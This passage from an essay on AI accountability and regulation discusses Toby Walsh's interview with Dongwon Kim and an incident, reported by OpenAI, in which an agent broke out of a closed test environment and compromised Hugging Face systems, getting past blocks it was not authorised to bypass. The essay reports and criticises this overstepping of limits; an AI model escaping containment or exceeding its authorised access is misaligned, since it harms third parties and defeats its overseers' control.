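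OpenAI is the obvious candidate to answer for the breach, since it built the agent and could have restricted it. It might argue that it never authorised the agent to get round the blocks. That defence gets weaker with every similar incident, because a company that knows its agents sometimes ignore barriers can hardly call the next breach unforeseeable. According to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide to such cases by the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July that an agent had broken out of a closed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Telling an agent the limits of its authority is not enough if it can still get past them.

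### Walsh's case for regulation

In his March 2025 interview with Dongwon Kim, Walsh said he had long argued for regulating AI because big technology companies care too much about their own profits, not because he feared AI would take over the world. Companies compete to build smarter AI but make far less effort to detect and correct its foolish decisions. Walsh wants governments to address existing problems through clear rules on bias, privacy and accountability, and considers the European Union's laws a good start.

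This adds something missing from Kim's argument. Telling users to check the answers costs a company far less than building a model that makes fewer mistakes. A model that often declines to answer may also lose customers to one that always answers. Kim's own figures suggest that companies have some choice, since models differ so much in how readily they respond that they don't know. Kim nevertheless addresses AI users and the universities that teach them. South Korea was already preparing a basic law on AI when Walsh gave the interview, but in the lecture Kim mentions regulation only in a list of measures against climate change.

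Walsh's advice to concentrate on existing problems has a weakness, because the list of existing problems keeps growing. An agent breaking into a government server would have sounded fairly hypothetical in March 2025, but it happened fifteen months later. The case also doesn't fit neatly under "foolish AI", because the agent showed terrible judgement about what it was allowed to do but was clever enough to get past the blocks.
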